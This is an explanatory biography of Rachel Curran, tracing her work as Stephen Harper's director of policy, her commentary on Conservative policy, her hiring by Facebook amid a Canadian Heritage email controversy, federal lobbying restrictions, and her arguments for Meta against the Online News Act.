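# Rachel Curran: career from the Harper government to Meta Canada

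## What did Rachel Curran do before and during the Harper government?

Rachel Curran is a Canadian lawyer and former political adviser who heads public policy in Canada for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. She presents Meta's positions to governments and legislators. In November 2026, for instance, she told a reporter that news was "very likely" to return to the two platforms in Canada, as Shankar reported in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (2026). A decade earlier, she was director of policy to Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister from 2006 to 2015. Her career is of interest mostly because she spent years in an office that companies work hard to reach when they want something from Ottawa, and now works for a company that wants, among other things, particular federal rules on payment for news and on artificial intelligence.

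### Law and provincial politics

Curran has a law degree from the University of Victoria, and her earliest known political jobs were in British Columbia, as chief of staff to two cabinet ministers. Both facts appear in Carleton University's *Carleton Appoints Rachel Curran as Practitioner-in-Residence* (2018), published when she took up the post after leaving government. Her biographies call her "a lawyer by training", which leaves it unclear whether she ever practised.

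The announcement doesn't name the ministers or give any years. Global Leadership Summit's *Rachel Curran*, a speaker biography from her time at Carleton, credits her with nearly fifteen years in public affairs. Carleton appointed her for the 2018–19 academic year, which suggests she started in about 2004. This estimate is rough, because the same "nearly 15 years" appears in Canada Strong and Free Network's *Rachel Curran*, a biography from a conservative organisation that dates from after she had joined Facebook. Someone evidently reused the sentence without updating the number.

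A minister's chief of staff manages the minister's political office, a small group of partisan aides who work alongside the department's permanent civil servants and leave when the minister does. The chief of staff also controls much of what reaches the minister and deals with the office of the premier, who heads the provincial government. According to the Canada Strong and Free Network biography, Curran's ministers had files "related to public safety". Besides policing, these included road safety, car insurance, gaming, the licensing and distribution of liquor, residential tenancy, consumer protection and emergency management.

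Much of this is everyday regulation, such as the rules on who may open a bar or how a landlord may treat a tenant. British Columbia also sells basic car insurance through a public corporation and runs its own wholesale liquor trade, so a minister with these files can both regulate a market and answer for the largest firm in it. It is not known what Curran advised on any particular file.

### Two offices for one prime minister

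In Ottawa she joined the Prime Minister's Office (PMO), which outsiders easily confuse with the Privy Council Office (PCO). The two shared a building in Harper's day. The PMO is political, and its staff are typically loyalists who change with each new leader, while the PCO employs permanent civil servants, according to a Toronto Metropolitan University journalism case study. The PMO has no statutory role. It is funded from the PCO's budget, and each prime minister decides its purpose. PCO officials told a House of Commons committee in 2009 that they offered non-partisan policy and legal advice, and advised the prime minister on the organisation of government, the running of cabinet and its committees, and senior appointments.

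Both offices work on the same proposals. A proposal usually starts in a department, whose minister signs a memorandum to cabinet setting out the options, a recommendation and the cost. Privy Council Office officials press the department on whether the plan is sound and whether other departments object. Meanwhile, the PMO policy adviser who covers the subject discusses with the minister's political staff whether the proposal fits what the party promised, who will be angry about it, and whether the prime minister wants it. A cabinet committee then discusses the memorandum, and the full cabinet confirms the committee's decision or reopens it. The prime minister, who chairs cabinet and sets its agenda, can stop the proposal at any stage.

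The director of policy manages the PMO's part in this. She assigns files to advisers, settles the political advice to the prime minister, and makes sure ministers' offices hear the answer. She has no vote in cabinet and no legal power to give orders to a minister or a civil servant. Her influence depends on access to the prime minister and on other people believing that she speaks for him. Derek Vanstone, a former deputy chief of staff to Harper, told Maclean's that convincing people they speak for the prime minister was the biggest challenge for a chief of staff, who ranks above the director of policy.

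Budgets go through a separate, more secretive process. The Department of Finance forecasts revenue and gathers requests from other ministers, and the finance minister and prime minister decide together what goes in. PMO policy staff review the proposed measures for the prime minister and negotiate them with the finance minister's aides. Most cabinet ministers don't see the full budget until late in the process. The finance minister then presents the budget to the House of Commons, which votes on it.

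How much influence political advisers have depends on the prime minister. Harper came to office wary of the civil service. In 2007 he told a radio host that dealing with the bureaucracy was probably the hardest practical thing a prime minister had to learn, as Wells recalls in *The PM as Dictator* (2018), a review of a book by Harper's former chief of staff Ian Brodie. Veterans of the Harper years told the IRPP, a Canadian public policy institute, that the government had less interest in having civil servants come up with policy. If they were right, the political policy staff mattered more under Harper than their formal job description suggests. Some members of Parliament resented them. Howard Anglin, who joined the PMO in May 2013 as a senior adviser on legal affairs and policy, wrote in Policy Options, the IRPP's magazine, that frustrated MPs' favourite epithet for people in the office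 was "kids in short pants".

### Her posts in the PMO

Curran held two titles there, director of personnel and administration and director of policy. The best evidence for when she held them is *PMO exempt staff from Government Electronic Directory Services (GEDS)*, an appendix to a Simon Fraser University thesis that reproduces the federal staff directory on six dates. ("Exempt" staff are political appointees, whom the civil service's hiring rules do not cover.)

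| Directory date | PMO political staff | Entry for Curran |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2011 | 95 | None; Paul Wilson heads policy |
| 6 July 2012 | 102 | Director of policy; director, personnel and administration |
| 17 July 2013 | 88 | Director of policy |
| 22 August 2014 | 82 | Director of policy |
| July 2015 | 87 | Director of policy |
| 31 August 2015 | 23 | None |

Curran is missing from the 2011 list, but she may already have worked in Harper's office, because the list also omits Nigel Wright, who was then his chief of staff. The list does show that someone else had the policy job. By July 2012 Curran had that job and was also running personnel and administration. A year later, the personnel unit had a manager, Monica Bernard, and the name of deputy chief of staff Joanne McNamara's unit included "Personnel and Administration", so Curran had given up those duties by then. It is unknown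 when she first took them on.

Less is on record about Curran's personnel job than about her policy one. She held it during a period of staff changes and modest savings in the PMO. Privy Council Office officials told a House of Commons committee in 2012 that the PMO was returning $500,000 from the 2011–12 year because of "continued reorganization of staff" and a re-examination of spending. That figure covers the whole office, so it is hard to credit to one director.

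A May 2012 article narrows the date of Curran's policy appointment. Laura Ryckewaert reported in the *Hill Times*, a newspaper that covers Parliament, that the PMO had merged its policy and stakeholder relations units in January, with Curran as director of both. Stakeholder relations is the PMO's term for contact with outside groups such as businesses, industry associations and charities. The blog Democracy Astray (2012) posted a copy of the article.

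Ryckewaert's article was about the change of mood under Wright, who came from the investment firm Onex and became chief of staff in January 2011. Until that May, the Conservatives had governed without a majority of seats, and Tim Powers, a former Conservative staffer, said the PMO had been "constantly on electoral war footing", but with a majority it could plan. Yaroslav Baran, who had once directed communications for a Harper campaign, attributed the merger to Wright's taste for "common sense management reform". Neither Baran nor Powers was working in the PMO at the time, and the article includes no comment from Curran, so this explanation comes from informed outsiders.

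The merger put the people who listened to interest groups and the people who advised the prime minister under one boss. Later that year, Glen McGregor of the *Ottawa Citizen* examined the federal lobbying registry for the first nine months of 2012, in an article that Democracy Astray (2012) also reproduced. He found that lobbyists had contacted Sean Speer, the PMO's senior economic policy adviser and a former director of its stakeholder relations, more often than anyone else in the government. Lobbyists for TD Bank, General Motors, GlaxoSmithKline and others reported 138 contacts with Speer, compared with 29 with Harper. Only about 40 per cent of all reported contacts were with ministers or members of Parliament; the rest were with aides and civil servants. McGregor did not write about Curran, and Speer's numbers don't measure her own contacts with lobbyists, but they show the kind of lobbying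 directed at the part of the office she had just taken over.

By July 2013 the directory listed a unit called "Planning and Stakeholder Relations" under a different director, Alykhan Velshi, so Curran ran the combined operation for eighteen months at most. She kept policy and continued to run it after Wright resigned in 2013 over a personal cheque to cover a senator's disputed expenses and Ray Novak, a long-serving Harper aide, replaced him as chief of staff.

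Her entry disappears from the directory between July and the end of August 2015. Harper had called an election at the start of August, and the list had shrunk from 87 names to 23. Political staff commonly leave the public payroll to work on a campaign, but it is unclear whether Curran did. The Conservatives lost in October, and the PMO's remaining political staff left with the government.

### Four years and $280 billion

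According to her Global Leadership Summit biography, Curran's policy job made her "directly responsible for setting and implementing the government's policy agenda" over four years, and she oversaw all major initiatives, including the annual $280-billion federal budget. The Canada Strong and Free Network biography has the same sentence without the dollar figure, and the Policy Options author page, *Rachel Curran*, includes the budget claim with the figure. The wording is so similar that these amount to one account, and speakers and authors normally supply such texts themselves. A member of Parliament quoted the Canada Strong and Free Network version when questioning her in October 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024).

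The figure of four years is about right. If she took over policy in the January 2012 reorganisation and stayed until the 2015 campaign, she served a little over three and a half years, or about four if she started in the second half of 2011.

The claim of breadth is also believable, within limits. The Canada Strong and Free Network biography describes her as "closely engaged" in everything from defence and trade to immigration, energy and Indigenous affairs. In July 2015 her unit had five advisers besides her, whose titles covered social affairs, fiscal and economic policy, infrastructure and transport, foreign affairs and trade, and defence, so someone in the unit probably did see most large proposals. But five advisers covering an entire federal government can comment on nearly everything while originating rather little. She also did not oversee all of the PMO's policy work. In 2013 the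 directory listed Anglin's legal affairs post outside her unit, and in 2014 and 2015 Speer, by then back in the PMO, worked as a special adviser under the chief of staff, with economic policy in his 2015 title.

The account claims too much when it credits Curran with "setting" the agenda, which Harper and the cabinet did. Departments did most of the implementing, under ministers who, unlike a director of policy, answered to Parliament for the results. It would be fairer to say that Curran ran the small staff that advised the prime minister on other people's proposals, and that she helped hold ministers to his decisions. This was still a great deal of influence for an unelected adviser.

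The $280 billion is roughly what the federal government spent in a year by the middle of the decade, including old-age benefits, transfers to the provinces and interest on the debt. Much of that flows automatically under existing law, and the part that a budget changes from one year to the next is far smaller. Jim Flaherty, and from 2014 Joe Oliver, presented those budgets as finance minister, and their department prepared them. Curran's unit had a fiscal adviser and would have reviewed the measures for Harper, so "oversaw the preparation" is defensible if it means oversight on the prime minister's behalf, but not control of the money.

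Journalists have tended to describe her more plainly. Curran reflected on working for Harper on the Playbook Canada podcast in February 2026, the week Conservatives gathered in Ottawa to celebrate twenty years since his first election victory. The notes to the episode, Politico's *Liberals flex, Conservatives reflect* (2026), introduce her as "a former top policy adviser to Harper", which the directory entries support. She also discussed technology policy and whether news might return to Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

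## What did she do and argue between government and Facebook?

After the Conservatives lost the October 2015 election, Curran spent about five years consulting, teaching and commenting on politics. Her articles from these years are the best evidence of her own views, because she was speaking for neither a prime minister nor Meta. She was not a detached observer, though, since she worked for Harper's consulting firm for at least part of this time.

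### Consulting, teaching and television

Curran was a senior associate at Harper & Associates, which the Canada Strong and Free Network describes as an international consulting firm led by Harper. She had the job by April 2018, when Carleton University mentioned it in announcing her appointment at the university. Neither source gives a start date.

Almost nothing is public about her clients, and neither source names a company, industry or country that she advised. The federal lobbying registry is unlikely to identify them, because the law bars former PMO aides from lobbying the federal government for five years after they leave, and consultants who only advise clients on how Ottawa works do not have to register. This matters a little because her articles touch on tax and regulation, and her author note in Policy Options covers her government career but omits the consulting firm. A reader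 who relied on the note could not tell whether a client had a stake in the subject, though there is no sign that one did.

Curran spent 2018–19 at Carleton as practitioner-in-residence in the Clayton H. Riddell Graduate Program in Political Management, which trains people for the kind of work she had done in the PMO. The program offers what Carleton calls Canada's first graduate degree in applied politics and admits twenty-five students a year. Its graduates work for ministers, members of Parliament, senators, lobbying firms and business associations. The practitioner-in-residence, a different person each year until then, was to mentor students, organise public events and teach two courses, which are not named in the announcement. Curran's colleagues included Paul Wilson, who had run policy in the PMO before her, and Guy Giorno, a former chief of staff to Harper.

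She was also a regular panellist on Power and Politics, a politics program on CBC News Network, the public broadcaster's news channel, but her biographies don't record what she said on air. In February 2018 she moderated a panel on feminism and conservatism at the Manning Networking Conference, an annual gathering of conservatives in Ottawa. A photograph of the panel appears with Lyle's *The Conservative dilemma* (2018), a column in the *Hill Times*, but the caption gives only the participants' names.

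### Variations on the Harper agenda

Curran's most substantial piece from this period is "Policy-making and the Conservative Party", which Policy Options published on 23 May 2017, four days before the party announced Harper's permanent successor. She agreed that the long leadership campaign had produced plenty of proposals. Erin O'Toole had a fifty-page plan that included a large income tax exemption for recent graduates. Andrew Scheer wanted to take taxes off home energy, Lisa Raitt wanted national strategies on autism and dementia, and Michael Chong wanted to double a tax benefit for low-income workers.

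She complained that many of the platforms were "relatively minor variations on the Harper agenda", by which she meant lower taxes, support for families and veterans, freer trade, immigration geared to the economy, and toughness on crime and terrorism. She thought these policies were sound, and enough to govern the country well. But she found very little new thinking about what automation would do to workers, how organisations use and misuse big data, or how to regulate new business models. She also thought the candidates had neglected the mismatch between training and jobs, the cost of social programs in an ageing country, and where Canada should trade if it could rely on neither the United States nor China. Apart from O'Toole, she wrote, the candidates offered little of substance on the government's "toxic" relationship with Indigenous people, and they had avoided health care, employment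 insurance and pensions almost entirely.

Curran gave each technology item only a few words. She did not say what misuse of data she had in mind or what rule she would write for a new business model, and she didn't mention artificial intelligence or any technology company. The article hardly amounts to a technology policy, but it does show that by 2017 she thought a party hoping to govern should have one.

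Maxime Bernier, the presumed front-runner, was the exception to the general caution. He proposed to abolish corporate subsidies and end supply management, the system that controls the production and price of Canadian milk, eggs and poultry. Curran argued that he could not keep both his promise to balance the budget within two years and his tax promises, which she called "eye-wateringly expensive". He had promised to eliminate the capital gains tax, cut the corporate tax rate from 15 to 10 per cent, reduce personal income tax to two brackets and raise the amount a person can earn tax-free. Balancing the budget would require major spending cuts even without these changes, because the Liberals were running deficits.

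Curran's argument is broadly hard to fault. The corporate tax cut alone would lose about a third of that tax's revenue, before counting any extra growth it might bring, and Bernier would have to match the loss with further spending cuts. But Curran didn't estimate the cost of his promises or subtract what he would save by ending the subsidies. She showed that his plan needed much deeper cuts than balancing the budget alone would, but not that no government could make them.

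### Why she thought the party was short of ideas

Curran gave four reasons for the caution:

1. Leadership races reward it. Candidates need the votes of committed party members, who want to hear that taxes will stay down and that victims will come before criminals. A candidate therefore spends the race proving to be a real conservative, and the full plan for governing has to wait.
2. Conservative policy comes from the bottom up. Any member can put forward a proposal through a local riding association, and it may reach a vote at the national convention. Curran approved of this, and contrasted it with a Liberal Party that she said took direction from a small, hand-picked elite.
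3. Conservatives distrust "big ideas", which many of them hear as code for bigger government and the taxes to pay for it.
4. The movement had no organisation devoted to working out conservative answers to new problems. Market-oriented think tanks did good work, mostly on fiscal questions, but she found them too slow to be of much use. The New Democrats had the Broadbent Institute, and the Liberals had friends in universities and business.

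Her argument about leadership races is probably her weakest. O'Toole and Bernier sought votes from the same members as the other candidates, and by her own account both had gone beyond the usual policies. Bernier then came within two percentage points of winning, so many members were evidently willing to vote for something other than Harper's program.

The lack of policy organisations is a better explanation, because it would apply under any leader and after the race. It also fits her approval of bottom-up policy. Members can say what worries them, but she thought it unrealistic to expect them to spot coming problems and draft solutions to complicated ones. She didn't show that the other parties' think tanks had done any better on automation or data.

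Curran's remedy was an organised and consistent conservative policy voice that would join debates and coordinate well-researched proposals for the party to use. She did not think the party should do this work itself, and cited Sean Speer, her former PMO colleague, who had argued that parties exist to fight elections. She also wrote that she knew "from experience" that a leader in government could not rely on the civil service alone for policy. She wanted the Manning Centre in Calgary to take on the work, and said it was well placed to do so but had chosen not to. She had found its latest conference "notably thin" on policy. She moderated the panel on feminism at the following year's conference. The centre later became the Canada Strong and Free Network, which published her biography.

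### Small steps, and large companies

Curran presented the conservative distrust of big ideas as both a virtue and a cause of the problem. She argued that Canada was a mature democracy that generally worked well, so governments should adjust existing programs before starting new ones, especially when entitlements already strained their budgets. She thought any politician's desire for a policy "legacy" should alarm people.

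This is in tension with her complaint about the lack of new thinking, unless she wanted a party to see problems early enough to deal with them through modest changes. That approach might work for skills training, but it is less convincing for employment insurance or health care. Later that year, she wrote that the existing arrangements in those areas were failing people and that countries with mixed public and private health systems got better results for less money. It is hard to see how small adjustments would turn Canada's system into one of those.

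Although she criticized Liberal elites and government programs, she also had reservations about free markets. She rejected the idea that there was one correct conservative ideology, and wrote that neither free trade nor unrestrained capitalism was an unqualified good. She thought conservatives should be open to consumer measures that restrict "abusive behaviour by corporations with particular market power". In October 2017 she added that Americans had turned against trade deals after years of decisions that put corporate objectives ahead of jobs and communities.

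In her remark about market power, Curran endorsed the principle that a conservative government may step in when a dominant company mistreats its customers. She did not say how to decide whether a company is dominant or what counts as abuse. She named no company or industry, and although she later joined Facebook, nothing in the article suggests that she meant technology companies. The likelier targets were phone and television providers, since Harper's government had promised consumers relief on mobile phone charges and television packages in 2013, when she was director of policy.

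### What Jennifer Ditchburn made of the argument

Scheer beat Bernier on 27 May. Two days later Jennifer Ditchburn, then editor-in-chief of Policy Options, quoted Curran in the magazine's *A fresh, or re-heated, Conservative menu?* (2017). Ditchburn applied to the new leader Curran's point that voters expect a government-in-waiting to anticipate problems. Scheer's promised tax breaks for home heating and private schooling seemed "quaint" to Ditchburn compared with the opioid crisis, the uncertain future of the North American trade agreement and the decline of the news media. She noted that when Harper first took office, artificial intelligence was not yet routine dinner-party conversation and few people had begun to understand gig work.

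Curran blamed the shortage of ideas on the leadership race, the party's habits and the missing think tanks, and she credited Harper with good policies for his time. Ditchburn put part of the blame on how Harper's government made policy. For years, she wrote, outside groups could not raise carbon taxes, safe-injection sites or national child care with the government, and they worded their testimony to parliamentary committees carefully to avoid seeming opposed to it. The bureaucracy faced limits on consulting outsiders and on opinion research. The government dropped the mandatory long-form census without any outside policy discussion.

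If that is right, the party lacked new ideas in 2017 partly because of how the government had operated while Curran was running policy in the PMO. She doesn't consider this possibility in her article. She had a chance to respond as the guest on the 30 May IRPP podcast, which was about how Scheer might develop policy, but the episode page has no transcript. The two women did agree that Scheer needed more than Harper's old platform.

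### Regulation, privacy and free speech

Curran's other articles for the magazine are closer to advice for people in government. In Policy Options' *Parliament returns policy work ramps up* (2016), she described how PMO staff prepare for the autumn session. A proposal may go to a cabinet committee several times before it becomes a bill. She wrote that the policy is "fully baked" by the time the bill reaches the House of Commons, and that governments very rarely withdraw or reverse a bill, although Parliament may amend it. This implies that outside groups have the best chance of influencing a law before the bill is introduced. But Curran wrote that policy staff usually had time for only a small fraction of the meeting requests they received.

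She also argued that political staff should watch regulation more closely. She wrote that departments are always doing work that the political level knows little about, and that the regulations they want can unpleasantly surprise ministers' offices and affected groups. Her example was a proposal that would have made people register canoes and kayaks with the federal government. The example suits her argument because hardly anyone would defend the rule. She did not discuss the risk that political review can also stop a useful regulation because a well-connected industry dislikes it.

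In *Handling public policy hot potatoes* (Policy Options, 2017), Curran set out six guidelines for sensitive subjects, most of them about preparation. She wrote that governments should know what voters really think, make their motives clear, consult the people affected before settling a policy, and line up outside supporters who can argue for it. She accused the Liberals of ignoring this when they announced tax changes for private corporations in midsummer.

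To her credit, she also used a failure of Harper's government. Bill C-30, introduced in February 2012, would have made telecommunications companies give the authorities basic subscriber information without a warrant and build systems that could intercept digital communications. Curran wrote that its scope had surprised both the companies and their customers, and that its effects on privacy "were not well understood". The government dropped it after a public backlash. She had become director of policy only about a month before the bill appeared, so others had probably done most of the work on it. She did not describe her own part.

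She mainly criticized the preparation and still thought the aim was right. She wrote that the Harper government never returned to the problem and that police still lacked the tools to fight online crime. Her claim about the government is too strong, because in 2014 Parliament passed its Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act, which revived several of Bill C-30's investigative powers, though not the warrantless disclosure or the interception requirement. Curran did not say whether she wanted those two measures back, so her position remains unclear on the privacy issues that would matter most to an internet company.

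She was more definite about speech. She ended the article by calling for open argument about difficult subjects and complaining that elites in Canada's media, universities, think tanks and businesses were often reluctant to tolerate dissent. She argued that suppressing an uncomfortable opinion does not get rid of it and only sends the people who hold it to "less productive outlets". She made an exception for hate speech and calls to violence. She did not discuss what social media companies should allow on their platforms.

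## How did she join Facebook and become its head of public policy in Canada?

Curran joined Facebook in 2020, most likely in the spring or summer, as a policy manager on its small Canadian team. She told a House of Commons committee on 24 October 2024 that she had been with the company for "almost five years", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. That would put her start around the end of 2019 if taken literally, but Facebook was still advertising the job in February 2020. She was there by January 2021, when members of Parliament wanted to know how Facebook had filled the position.

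### An email to Canadian Heritage

The MPs' questions were about Kevin Chan, then Facebook's head of public policy in Canada. On 11 and 12 February 2020, he exchanged emails about the opening with Owen Ripley, a director general at the Department of Canadian Heritage. Chan asked Ripley to circulate the job posting, and Ripley agreed. The email dates come from a written question that New Democrat MP Alexandre Boulerice later put to the government, posted on openparliament.ca (2021).

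Ripley's branch handled broadcasting and copyright, where the government was considering new rules for internet companies. After the press reported the emails that autumn, Heather McPherson, another New Democrat, complained to the heritage minister, Steven Guilbeault. In her letter, the NDP's *Regarding the close relationship between the Liberal government and web giants*, she pointed out that the exchange came only weeks after the Yale report, a review of communications law, warned that competition from companies like Facebook was devastating local media. She also noted that Chan had once worked for the Liberal Party.

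Guilbeault learned of the emails on 28 October 2020, and his chief of staff raised them that day with Hélène Laurendeau, the department's senior civil servant. Laurendeau reviewed them under the public service's ethics codes and conflict-of-interest rules, and finished on 3 November. According to the government's answer to Boulerice, on openparliament.ca, she decided that sharing publicly available information was "not a reprehensible act" and that nothing further was required. She reported this to the minister orally. The government did not say in its answer whether Ripley had passed the posting on.

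### "Too cozy"

The Commons heritage committee took up the subject on 29 January 2021. By then Facebook had even more at stake in the department's work, because Guilbeault had introduced a bill to make digital platforms invest in Canadian culture. He told the committee that two more bills would follow, on online hate and payment for news.

Kevin Waugh, a Conservative, said that a personal email from Chan to an official in such a department was "too cozy", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2021). He cited a rule requiring public servants to report conflicts of interest arising from firm offers of employment. That rule doesn't obviously fit the case, since an advertisement is not an offer and nobody said that Ripley wanted the job. McPherson's criticism was more careful. When Laurendeau repeated that sharing the posting was not reprehensible,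 McPherson replied that it was perhaps "not advisable" either.

Guilbeault denied any coziness with Facebook. He said it was only one of fifty to sixty organisations the department had consulted on online hate, and that the posting was the only such case in the past year. He and Julie Dabrusin, a Liberal MP, also accused the critics of undermining trust in the public service, and he cited the attack on the United States Capitol three weeks earlier as a warning of where that could lead. This was out of proportion, since the critics had questioned one official's judgment about one email. McPherson answered that holding the government to account was her job.

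Chan and Curran appeared in the second hour with Marc Dinsdale, who ran Facebook's news partnerships. Chan said the company had advertised the job on its careers site and shared it widely on social media and with policy specialists in business, government and non-profit groups. Candidates had to apply online and go through interviews. Only Curran received an offer. Chan denied that Facebook had tried to recruit directly from Canadian Heritage. He said it had interviewed nobody from the department, but had interviewed people from several political parties, including the New Democrats.

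He also defended the movement of people between government and business in general, saying it helped each side understand the other. He pointed out that the public service had run its own exchange program, Interchange Canada, since 1971.

Chan was less clear about whom else he had approached. When Boulerice asked whether he had ever asked political staff to circulate a Facebook posting, Chan said he did not believe so, and that there had been "no purposeful attempt" to ask specific people to circulate it. Taken literally, the second statement is hard to reconcile with the request to Ripley, although Ripley was a civil servant and the question was about political staff.

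Waugh put his first question to Curran because of her years in the PMO. He asked whether it was typical for an outside organisation to send a job notice to a government employee for circulation. She tried to pass the question to Chan, then said that "the public policy talent pool in Canada is quite small" and that postings commonly circulated among government employees. Nobody asked how she herself had heard about the job.

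Open advertising is a good answer to the suspicion that Facebook had offered the position privately to a friendly official, but it doesn't address McPherson's objection that the company was asking a favour of someone who was helping to write its rules. The small talent pool Curran cited explains why Facebook looked for candidates in government, but it also means that officials may one day want jobs at the companies they regulate, which is a good reason to keep some distance between them.

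None of this suggests that Curran owed her job to the department. She had left government more than four years before the emails, and she had worked for the Conservatives, so she would be unlikely to benefit from a cozy relationship with the Liberals. Not all the MPs remained concerned. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal, said the email had been "adequately dealt with", and Scott Aitchison, a Conservative, accepted Facebook's explanation.

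Aitchison then asked Curran whether healthy questions about the public service were good for democracy, and she said they were. She thought Laurendeau had answered "well and sufficiently", but that opposition parties should be able to ask such questions and get responses. Her view differed somewhat from that of the minister, who had treated much of the criticism as an attack on the institution.

### From policy manager to head of public policy

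Curran attended that hearing as Chan's subordinate. *Think Facebook's bad news?* (Patriquin, 2021), a profile of Chan in the business publication The Logic, describes how he had also come to Facebook from political work. He had been an assistant to the head of the Privy Council Office before becoming head of policy in 2009 for Michael Ignatieff, the Liberal leader of the opposition. He later worked for the federal privacy commissioner and McGill University, and Facebook approached him in 2014. After Facebook hired Curran, its Canadian policy team included people who had run policy for a Liberal leader and for a Conservative prime minister. That would help the company deal with whichever party is in power, although Facebook has not said that it chose her for this reason.

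Patriquin put the team at three people in December 2021, with Chan still in charge. The team met officials, but Chan told the heritage committee that it also supplied the local political and cultural knowledge Facebook needed to apply its content rules in Canada. Curran, for example, had worked with the Centre for Israel and Jewish Affairs, an advocacy group, and others on searches for hateful terms.

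Curran was still public policy manager when she answered questions in Parliament on 26 April 2022 (openparliament.ca, 2022). By her appearance on 8 May 2023 she was head of public policy for Canada (openparliament.ca), so she was promoted between those dates.

Chan stayed at the company and appeared with Curran at the May 2023 meeting, where the House of Commons transcript lists him as global policy director. His biography, the International Institute of Communications' *Kevin Chan*, says he led the Canadian team for seven years and later ran global policy campaigns, with responsibility for a $50-million fund for research and programs in virtual and augmented reality. Counting from 2014, he would have stopped leading the Canadian team in about 2021 or 2022, so he may have moved on some months before Curran got the title.

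Sources differ on Curran's current title. In November 2026 Politico called her "director of public policy at Meta Canada", in a passage quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). Shankar, writing about the same Politico interview, called her head of public policy. "Head" is the safer choice because she appeared before Parliament under that title in 2023 and 2024. The difference probably means little, since Chan introduced himself at the 2021 hearing as both Facebook's director of policy for Canada and its head of policy. Neither November report mentions a change in Curran's job.

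### The five-year lobbying restriction

The *Lobbying Act* bans former PMO aides from lobbying for five years. The ban applies to former "designated public office holders", who include ministers and the political staff in their offices. Lobbying here means communicating with federal officials or politicians, for pay, about matters such as bills, regulations and policies.

How strict the ban is depends on the new employer. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying's *Five-year restriction on lobbying for former designated public office holders* sets out three cases:

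- A consultant may not lobby for any client, or arrange meetings between clients and officials.
- An employee of an organisation, such as a charity, union or chamber of commerce, may not lobby for it at all.
- An employee of a corporation may lobby for it, as long as this is not "a significant part" of the person's work.

Because Facebook is a corporation, the exception allowed Curran to do a limited amount of lobbying for it straight away. If she had joined a chamber of commerce in 2020, she could not have lobbied for it until her five-year ban ended.

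The commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told MPs in November 2020 that there was "no explanation" for this distinction and that the rule should be the same for both kinds of employer, according to openparliament.ca. She also said that the exception covered people who spent less than 20 per cent of their work on lobbying. For a full-time employee, 20 per cent is roughly thirty hours in four weeks.

Bélanger has since made the limit much tighter. Since 19 January 2026, a former office holder at a corporation breaks the rule by spending eight hours or more on lobbying in any four-week period, including time spent preparing for meetings and drafting letters. She cannot remove the exception because it is in the Act. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying's *Backgrounder* (2025) says Parliament is supposed to review the Act every five years but had last done so in 2012, without amending it. A Commons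 committee was reviewing it again in 2026.

For Curran, the restriction overlapped with her time at Facebook by less than nine months. Facebook was still advertising the job in mid-February 2020, and her restriction would have ended around the start of that November, or a little earlier if she left the PMO during the 2015 election campaign. The exact day she left is not public, but the Harper government left office at the start of November 2015, and several other people's restrictions ended on 3 or 4 November 2020, according to the list of exemptions kept by the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying. Curran is not on the list, so she evidently did not get an exemption.

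She did not need one to take the job. The law limited how much she could lobby in those months but allowed other work, such as advising colleagues or helping to apply Facebook's content rules. How she divided her time is unknown, and there is no report that she broke the limit. The eight-hour rule came more than five years too late to affect her.

Her appearances before parliamentary committees did not break these rules either. Her restriction had expired by the January 2021 hearing, and the Act does not apply to submissions made to a committee on the public record.

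### Matthew Green's questions

An MP next raised Curran's past on 24 October 2024, almost four years after her lobbying restriction had ended. She was testifying to the Commons ethics committee for its study of disinformation, along with witnesses from Google, TikTok and X. Matthew Green, a New Democrat, began by reading from her biography and asked whether she had been Harper's director of policy.

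"Yes, and I'm very proud of that work, MP Green," Curran said. She confirmed that she had also worked for Harper's consulting firm but said she was no longer involved with it. When Green asked whether her government work had included foreign affairs, she said it had.

Green then brought up a Human Rights Watch report that accused Meta of suppressing posts in support of Palestinians. All but one of the 1,050 cases he cited from it concerned content supporting Palestine. He asked what Meta had done since to protect these users' freedom of expression. Curran began to describe the company's response to the war in Gaza, and when Green cut in, she asked whether he wanted to hear the answer or "posture politically". He said he wanted to raise something positive, and turned to an Israeli influence campaign that Meta had uncovered.

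Green never explained how her biography related to the report. From the order of his questions, a listener might infer that someone who had advised Harper, a strong supporter of Israel, might favour Israel in her work at Meta. But Green did not ask whether she had taken part in any decision about Palestinian content, and the House of Commons transcript shows that he asked about other things in his second turn. By Green's own account, the report found the problem to be "systemic and global", which gives little reason to focus on the Canadian office.

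Chan had told MPs in 2021 that the Canadian policy team helped the company interpret its content rules, so it would still have been fair to ask what part Curran played in that and how Meta guarded against political bias. Her answers to Green establish only that she had worked for Harper in government and afterwards at his firm, that she had since left the firm, and that she was proud of the government work.

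## What positions has she put forward for Meta in Canada?

The Online News Act has come up at most of Curran's appearances before Parliament since 2023, including hearings on artificial intelligence and fraud. The Act applies to large platforms that make news from Canadian outlets available to people in Canada, including through links. These platforms must bargain with the outlets over payment, and if talks and mediation fail, an arbitration panel can choose one side's final offer. A platform can avoid this by reaching enough voluntary deals to get an exemption from the CRTC, the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Google got its exemption by agreeing to pay $100 million a year until 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a blog post critical of Meta.

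Meta blocked news instead, starting in August 2023. The law professor Michael Geist (2024) explained that the company believes a platform without news links falls outside the Act and so does not have to bargain with anyone. Curran had warned MPs of this before the bill passed, telling the heritage committee that a team was already preparing to remove news, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Meta has team working to block news on Facebook, Instagram*.

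### Who gains from a news link

Curran's main argument against paying publishers for news is that they already benefit more than Meta when their stories appear on its platforms. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 8 June 2026 that publishers had posted their stories voluntarily, and that Meta estimated the benefit to them at about $300 million a year. In December 2023 she told the ethics committee that news had "very little commercial value" to Facebook or Instagram, according to openparliament.ca. She said Meta was very different from Google because it did not scrape news from the internet or aggregate it in search results.

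The block has given this argument some support. Geist noted that many Canadian news sites lost significant traffic, so the links were worth something to them. But the case for the Act is mostly about bargaining power. If an outlet can't reach its readers without a particular platform, it has to accept whatever the platform offers, even if both sides gain from the links. MediaPolicy.ca considers Google's dominance of search the best example. The case is weaker against Meta, which has managed without Canadian news for more than three years. The $300 million is Meta's own estimate, and Curran did not tell the committee how the company calculated it.

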